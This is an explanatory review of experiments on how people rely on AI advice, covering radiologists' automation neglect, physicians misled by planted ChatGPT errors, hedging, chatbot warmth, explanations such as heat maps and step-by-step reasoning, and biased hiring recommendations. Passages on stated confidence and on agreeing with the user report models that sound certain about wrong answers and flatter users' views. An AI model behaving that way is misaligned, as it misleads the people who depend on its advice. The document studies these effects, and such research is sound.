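A radiologist who has seen the software mark three skin folds as tumours in one morning may dismiss its fourth mark, even though this one is a cancer. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm is the better forecaster. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* attributes to Madhavan and Wiegmann the related finding that people penalised a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate.

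Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The two findings are compatible because participants in the first set of experiments turned against an algorithm after watching it fail, whereas those who showed appreciation had not seen the algorithm fail. A radiologist might therefore trust new software too much at first and too little later, because a few memorable errors influenced them more than its overall record.

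People also reject advice from an AI they have never seen fail. Recruiters with the perfect AI were told in their instructions that its recommendations were correct more than 99% of the time, and the practice rounds confirmed this. They still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, even though all of them were right.

In Dell'Acqua's model, aversion to AI advice improves decisions, because someone who underrates the AI checks its advice more often. But this holds only because checking never fails in the model. A real radiologist who distrusts a good program will replace some of its right answers with wrong ones of her own.

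### Counting the same evidence twice

The most informative study of radiologists who underuse AI is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in July 2023), an experiment with 227 radiologists. They estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's estimated probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same cases with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test.

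The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their performance on average. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. They performed better with the AI when its predictions were highly confident, but worse when its predictions were uncertain. Access to the AI also helped radiologists who were unsure and made those who were confident perform worse. Clinical history, by contrast, improved their readings.

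Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the evidence. They found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also reports automation neglect.

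An invented example shows how the two errors interact. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease (odds of 1 to 9) before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI's output alone would also multiply the odds by six. If the AI has picked up something she hasn't seen, she should multiply again, which gives 36 to 9, or 80%. If it has only detected the same shadow, it adds nothing, and she should stay at 40%.

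Now suppose she always treats the AI as independent but gives it half the weight it deserves. In the standard model of such errors, she multiplies her odds by the square root of six, about 2.4, instead of by six. She arrives at 62% whether or not the AI is actually independent.

| | Correct probability | Her estimate | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI detected the same shadow | 40% | 62% | Moves too far towards the AI |
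| The AI detected something new | 80% | 62% | Doesn't move far enough |

The same habit makes her rely on the AI too much in the first case and too little in the second. Agarwal and colleagues show that if radiologists only underweighted the AI's advice, they would still do better with it than without it. The harm comes from treating overlapping evidence as independent. The study does not establish whether radiologists make this mistake because they reason badly or because they misunderstand how the AI works.

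The same person can therefore rely too much and too little on AI advice in a single afternoon. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, described the situation in a 2025 RSNA press release as being "stuck between distrust and dependence". People can also make the two errors on different parts of the same task. In a 2021 study of clinical text annotation, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, experts compensated for the errors in a program's suggestions but took less initiative. A radiologist who behaved like them would delete the software's false marks but still miss a tumour it had not marked.

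Telling people to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, doesn't solve this problem. The radiologist in the example would be right about the first patient, at 40%, if she ignored the AI, and right about the second, at 80%, if she gave it full weight, but either way she would be badly wrong about the other patient. To get both right, she would have to know whether the AI had responded to the shadow she had already seen, which she can't work out from the probability on the screen.

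## Does fluent text from a chatbot make wrong advice harder to reject?

A chatbot could add reasons to the probability on the radiologist's screen. It might write that the dense area has a soft edge and looks like overlapping tissue, so routine screening is appropriate. If that advice is wrong, the reasons may well make it harder to reject than a bare score. It would also be worded as confidently as correct advice, and the chatbot can be friendly or agree with whatever she has just typed.

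It is plausible that fluent text makes wrong advice harder to reject, but this is largely untested. Sánchez reviewed the research in October 2026 and found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely. Experiments show that people often accept wrong advice from chatbots, and that certain kinds of wording affect how often they do. But the experiments don't show that the same wrong advice misleads people more when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a score or a colleague.

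### Physicians with wrong suggestions from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources.

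Half of the physicians got the six suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of them. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the planned errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
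|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate how much a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy. They appear to cover all six cases, and both groups had sound suggestions for three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap in accuracy on the other three was about 28 points. Looking at the suggestions was also optional, and only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss among those who did may therefore have been even larger.

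"Diagnostic accuracy" here is a composite score weighted heavily toward the choice of most likely diagnosis. Under the registration, the best choice earns 18 points, a reasonable alternative earns 9, and items such as a supporting finding or a next step earn at most one point each. A physician who adopted a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT would therefore lose many points even if the rest of her reasoning was good.

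The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so, as with Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, we can't separate the harm from wrong advice from the loss of help from right advice. Nor can we tell whether the course helped, since everyone took it. The results show only that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, went on to test a further safeguard with 72 physicians.)

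The researchers inserted the errors, so the trial measures how well physicians catch wrong advice, not how often ChatGPT-4o or any newer model gives it.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect. If they are right, the trial shows that advice in general influences doctors, rather than a danger specific to chatbots. The trial can't test their claim because all the advice came from ChatGPT.

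The missing control group would receive the same wrong suggestions, in the same words, but believe that a colleague wrote them. If those physicians did just as badly, Zwaan and colleagues would be right about the source. To test whether fluency matters, researchers would also need a group that saw each wrong diagnosis as a single line with no argument, because the first two groups would have read the same fluent text. A group with no advice would show how many physicians would have made the mistakes anyway.

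The closest evidence, from the experiment on labelled advice mentioned earlier, supports the objection. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases with advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Humans wrote the advice, but it was labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

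Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't help them reject wrong advice. In the two cases where the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave wrong answers to both.

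Each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. The advice was also fixed text from before the chatbot era, and participants couldn't question it or ask for more detail. A 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but only correct advice, and it did find higher accuracy when the advice was labeled as AI. So the label can matter, but the follow-up can't show whether it makes wrong advice more persuasive.

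Wrong advice can mislead people even without a persuasive argument. In the study mentioned earlier, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast cases from written findings, without images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an estimated cancer risk and a brief interpretation, which were either correct or deliberately wrong.

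| Correct recommendations for the patient | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Residents in years 1 to 3, cancer cases only | 92.0% | 48.0% |

The junior residents did much worse with wrong estimates, even though the advice was little more than a number. On the cancer cases, about half of their recommendations were wrong when the estimate was falsely low, although each percentage behind that figure comes from only 25 answers. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates, with a median confidence of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. The senior residents' confidence in the wrong estimates was just 1, and their recommendations were hardly any worse.

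No resident saw the same wrong risk estimate with a page of fluent reasoning, so the study can't show whether prose would have made the estimate harder to reject. Researchers have begun to compare formats for an LLM's reasoning in radiology, as in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, but that work doesn't compare prose with a bare score.

### An answer in place of "I don't know"

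A radiologist who can't decide whether a dense area is suspicious can ask for another image or a colleague's opinion. A chatbot that always gives an answer might make her less likely to ask. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this problem more generally in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to the LLM Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong. In the first four experiments, these participants chose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents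 for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
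| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". In the unpaid version of experiment 3, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% without AI to 87% with it. About 30 of those 47 points correspond to fewer "I don't know" answers, and the other 17 to fewer right answers, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right without AI. People with AI were also more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

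Payment helped somewhat. In experiment 3, paid participants asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and they gave more right answers and declined more often. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. At the average rates in the table, a paid participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it. Where payment raised people's willingness to decline, it did so by about the same amount with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a weaker effect among people with AI.

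Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. It was, but participants had little way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right might reasonably expect it to know the colour of a turtle. The experiments are better evidence that people doubt less when given a ready answer than that they were foolish to accept it.

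The experiments also don't show what role fluency played, because no group received the same answers from a person or as a single word. Marcoccia and colleagues say that people may have trusted the AI, felt that answering was less risky once an answer was available, or mistaken fluency for knowledge. They also haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, as it is for radiologists.

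The high error rate was part of the design, as in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Marcoccia and colleagues also gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others.

### Stated confidence and hedging

People tend to read a statement without caveats as a confident one. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute chatbots' habit of making such statements partly to training. Developers adjust models using human ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. A model trained this way may sound as sure about a wrong diagnosis as about a right one.

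Asking a model how confident it is may not help much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which LLMs reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Those models are old, but newer ones still seldom express doubt unless asked. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle task where a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from a set of similar ones. Even when a description could fit several pieces, the AI usually chose one without asking which was meant. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

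The researchers then showed 210 people recordings of such exchanges and asked whether they would accept the AI's choice. People who saw only the AI's original message accepted 78% of the wrong choices and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers improved the messages by describing the chosen piece precisely and expressing doubt whenever the choice was wrong. People then accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

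This is good evidence that wording affects reliance, but the researchers knew which choices were wrong, which no chatbot does. In another version, they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance. Those hedges made people more doubtful without improving their decisions, and could do more harm than good. A chatbot that added "I'm not certain" to its comments on random mammograms would make the radiologist hesitate without helping her find the tumour the chatbot had missed.

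### Warmth

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a friendly manner makes wrong answers more persuasive. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, along with a chatbot's answers, which were wrong half the time. One group had a neutral chatbot and the other had a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

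When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (p = 0.030). This measured effect on overreliance is fragile. Warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost the same amount, but this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest interpretation is that warmth makes people a little more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, which is possible because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

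Warmth didn't significantly change how often people checked the answers either. Checking was mostly a personal habit. 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, so its errors apparently didn't make them suspicious.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't significantly improve accuracy on those questions. But the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, so checking may help more on other questions.

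### Agreeing with the user

Models also tend to agree with what users have said, even when it is wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that training on human ratings can strengthen this tendency. There is less evidence on how this agreement affects reliance than on the effects of hedging or warmth, and some of it suggests that people rely less on a chatbot that agrees with them.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, distinguished agreeing with a person's conclusion from agreeing with her reasons. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who valued friendship over achievement, one adviser recommended the party for the sake of the friendship, and another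 recommended it because it would be good for her reputation. The third recommended staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants picked the third kind of adviser 40% of the time, the one that matched both their conclusion and their reasons 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their conclusion 29% of the time. People may like advice that challenges their decision while respecting what they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking. Some participants may have already wanted to stay at home, so the adviser meant to disagree with them would have agreed.

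The preference also faded when people chose advisers for new tasks, and in 38% of cases they wouldn't let any of the advisers act on their behalf. The dilemmas had no right answers, so Park and colleagues measured which adviser people liked, not how often they accepted wrong advice.

The quiz tournament described earlier comes closer to measuring that, since teams usually kept a wrong answer when one AI happened to give the same one, even if the other AI had the right answer. The risk may be greater when a radiologist tells a chatbot that a lump looks benign and then asks for its assessment, because its agreement may only reflect what she told it. The quiz AIs had answered without seeing the team's answer.

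## Do explanations help people notice that the AI is wrong?

Explanations sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes, but more often they make little difference, and in some experiments they led people to accept more wrong advice. The hope is that a radiologist who can see why the software graded a mammogram BI-RADS 2 will reject the grade if the reason is bad.

Explanations can show that a model relies on a bad reason. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a 2024 review, describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors of imminent death was a visit from a priest, so its predictions could go wrong if a hospital changed its pattern of religious visits. But someone who examines a model this way has time to look at many patients, while a radiologist has one scan and perhaps a minute to read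 it.

### What each kind of explanation reveals

Some models are simple enough for a person to trace how they get from input to output. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that such models often can't handle the complexity of medical images. Complex networks can handle it but need a separate technique to show roughly what influenced their output.

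| Explanation | What the radiologist sees | What she can check | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours over the areas that most influenced the output | Whether those areas matter for the diagnosis | How the AI interpreted them |
| Box | An outline around an area of interest | Whether there is a lesion inside it | Which features of the area counted |
| Similar case | A typical image of the suggested diagnosis | Whether her patient's scan looks like it | Which similarities counted |
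| Written reasoning | Findings, and the steps from them to a diagnosis | Whether each finding is on the scan | Whether the AI really reached its answer that way |

In the opening scene, a heat map might colour the dense area whether the software had classified it as a tumour or as overlapping tissue. It would show the radiologist that the software had responded to the right place, which could reassure her even though the grade was wrong. A written claim that the area has a soft edge would be easier to test, because she could look at the edge. None of these explanations offers much protection against omission errors, because software that has not responded to a tumour will not produce an explanation for that spot.

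### Why a better score can mislead

Explanations looked useful in early experiments because people were more accurate with them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that explanations could have raised accuracy just by persuading people to follow the AI blindly, since in the studies they reviewed, people working with the AI never did better than the AI alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

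Bansal and colleagues therefore tested an AI that was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the 50 reviews and 65% of the 20 logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

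On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words explaining the answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong.

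An explanation can be true and still mislead. In one example, the AI wrongly judged a mixed book review to be positive and highlighted its most positive sentence. The review did contain that praise, but a reader who stopped there could miss the negative ending. When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues tried also highlighting evidence for the opposite verdict. People then agreed with these uncertain answers less often, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

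Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to trust it less.

### Boxes and typical examples on chest X-rays

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and opened each image before seeing advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas of the X-ray that supported the suggested diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of that diagnosis beside the patient's own. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds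 of explanation.

When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time and those shown typical examples 85.3%. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples. Across all eight cases, the averages were about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples, and someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. The boxes therefore helped because physicians accepted more of the right advice, as people did with the richer display in the used-car experiment. There was no sign that the boxes helped physicians catch errors.

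The small difference on wrong advice was not significant, but each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the study could have missed a real difference. It also had no group without explanations, so its results can't show whether a box makes wrong advice more persuasive than no explanation does.

Physicians shown boxes tended to agree with the AI sooner, which the researchers interpret as reliance without verification. That may be too harsh, since a box shows a physician where to look and could make checking faster. Physicians shown boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful than those shown examples did, so they may not have noticed the boxes' influence. In an RSNA press release, Paul Yi, a senior member of the team, advises radiologists to stay aware of such pitfalls, which is hard to do if they don't notice the influence.

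### When the reason is visibly bad

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice when an AI's reasons were plainly irrelevant. They gave hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six cases came with AI predictions, and for three of those cases the predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

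According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heat maps. One biased model used signs of age, such as bone density, to diagnose pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

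Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. Healthcare Dive gives the changes from that baseline, from which the last figure follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and that recovery was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, because the researchers had made the fault visible. But colour outside the lungs shows only that the model had a poor reason to predict pneumonia, and the patient may still have it. A clinician who spotted the fault still had to make the diagnosis herself, and these clinicians were not radiologists.

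Specialists have not gained much from heat maps either. In the 2023 mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists opened them in most cases but made no fewer errors. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last gain was not statistically significant, and because the heat map always came last, the gain might only reflect another look at the scan.

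The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust, but these ratings don't measure whether the maps help anyone catch an error.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

People may ignore an explanation because checking it takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the same trade-off between effort and accuracy that Dell'Acqua's recruiter model uses. People can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. A good explanation reduces overreliance by making the answer easy to check.

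In a simplified example, a right answer is worth 10 points, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person who does the task herself is always right. If she checks an explanation and finds an error, she then has to do the task as well. The table shows the average value of each choice after subtracting her effort.

| | Easy task (effort 1) | Hard task (effort 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 8.0 | 8.0 |
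| Do the task alone | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Check an explanation that takes 0.5 effort | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Check an explanation that takes 3 effort | 6.8 | 5.8 |

On the hard task, the cheap check costs 0.5 each time and another 6 in the one case in five where the AI is wrong, so its average value is 10 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 8.3. With no explanation, she would do the easy task herself and accept the AI's answer on the hard one. The cheap explanation doesn't change how many errors she catches on the easy task, because she would have caught them anyway. On the hard task, it makes checking the best choice. The laborious explanation is never worth reading. In this example, checking beats accepting only when:

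Effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × (value of a right answer − effort of doing the task alone)

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no difference on the smallest mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or on medium-sized ones, where they had expected a benefit. A second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. These worked no better than no explanation.

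Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong. In a different study, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

The theory could explain the results for logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, since following an argument for an answer can take about as much effort as working out the answer. But explanations make errors easier to spot in mazes than in scans. Anyone can recognise a wall, and every wrong exit came with a visibly broken path, whereas medical software can give a plausible explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

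The maze AI was also wrong one time in five. In the earlier screening example, only about 1 all-clear in 1,500 was wrong, so by the formula above, a check would be worthwhile only if it took very little effort relative to the value of catching an error.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

The best evidence that written explanations can help radiologists comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment that Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues published in April 2026. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others got GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one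 diagnosis.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right (first on the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

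Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to override GPT-4. The comparison with the list supports this, because radiologists were far less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when they saw the reasoning. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a single diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the single diagnosis seems to come from radiologists following correct advice more often and from GPT-4 being correct more often.

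The comparison also rests on few errors. GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with the list, and these were not all the same cases. When the researchers analysed only the cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. But that test left out the cases where the format was most likely to matter. A broader analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

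Radiologists often chose the first diagnosis on the list even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of others. Length doesn't explain the difference between the lists and the step-by-step explanations, since the lists averaged 209 words and the explanations 189.

### Checking the explanation against the scan

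The results make sense if an explanation helps only when the reader can check it against the scan more easily than she could diagnose the patient from scratch, and when the check reveals whether the answer is wrong. A path through a wall met both conditions. The heat maps over bone were easy to check, but they showed only that the model's reason was poor, not whether its answer was wrong. The highlighted praise in a book review was easy to find, but finding it did not show whether the whole review was positive.

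The quiz tournament offers some support for this account. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues from the question, which teams could check against the question itself, helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But people also trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, while coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

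For the radiologist assessing the dense area, the most useful explanation would be a specific claim she can check against the scan, such as "the edge is smooth all the way round". She can see that the edge is irregular, so if the benign grade depends on a smooth edge, she has a reason to reject it. The same explanation could reassure a trainee who can't tell an irregular edge from overlapping tissue. This is an inference from other tasks, because no experiment described here gave radiologists the same wrong advice with explanations that differed only in how easy they were to check against the scan.

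## Do people correct AI hiring advice that is unfair?

People don't reliably correct unfair hiring advice. In one experiment, they adopted most of it. In another, professionals ignored most of the AI's advice but still favoured the groups it favoured. The most encouraging evidence comes from Danish recruiters, who contacted a more even mix of men and women than their software recommended.

### Unfair advice with no wrong answers

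Suppose a recruiter fills 200 vacancies. Each has two equally qualified finalists, a man and a woman, and the software recommends one of them. It recommends the man 120 times and the woman 80 times, and the recruiter accepts every recommendation.

She made a good choice for every vacancy, because either finalist would have done the job well. The measures of overreliance described earlier would not detect a problem, since they count wrong advice that people accept, and none of this advice was wrong. Yet the men had a 60% chance of getting the job and the women had a 40% chance.

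The table shows how hard it would be for her to notice the bias. The last column gives the chance that unbiased software would favour men at least this strongly.

| Vacancies filled | Men and women recommended | Chance with unbiased software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 38% |
| 20 | 12 and 8 | 25% |
| 50 | 30 and 20 | 10% |
| 200 | 120 and 80 | 0.3% |

The recruiter would need a long record of decisions, sorted by gender, before she had good reason to suspect the software. If 20 recruiters had filled ten vacancies each, none of them would have seen anything unusual. Even a recruiter who knew about the bias would struggle to correct it case by case. To balance the totals, she would have to choose the woman in 20 of the 120 cases where the software recommended the man, and she could not tell from the applications which 20.

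### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to biased AI advice about equally qualified candidates in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Their 528 participants were members of the American public rather than recruiters. They signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 39% reported a little experience in hiring or managing staff.

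The participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as computer systems analyst, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. Their names and memberships in student or cultural groups signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so a careful participant had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

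Participants first chose without AI and then in three scenarios with simulated advice. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, and severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group. Moderately biased advice favoured either white candidates or the other group, at about the rate that three real language models favoured white candidates when the researchers used them to rank résumés. Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 scenarios and discarded another 774 because the participant had picked the unqualified man or the early advice contained an error.

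The table shows how often white candidates got two of the three places. The figures for moderately biased advice are averages across the three racial comparisons.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
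| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75.0% | 77% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25.0% | 24% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI advice, participants chose candidates from each group about equally often. With moderately biased advice, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did. They followed severely biased advice in 85% to 91% of scenarios, whichever group it favoured.

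The 90% figure is the share of scenarios, not of interview places. When white candidates got two places in 90.4% of scenarios, they received about 63% of all places, up from 50% without AI. This is a large shift, close to the maximum of two-thirds that the rules allowed.

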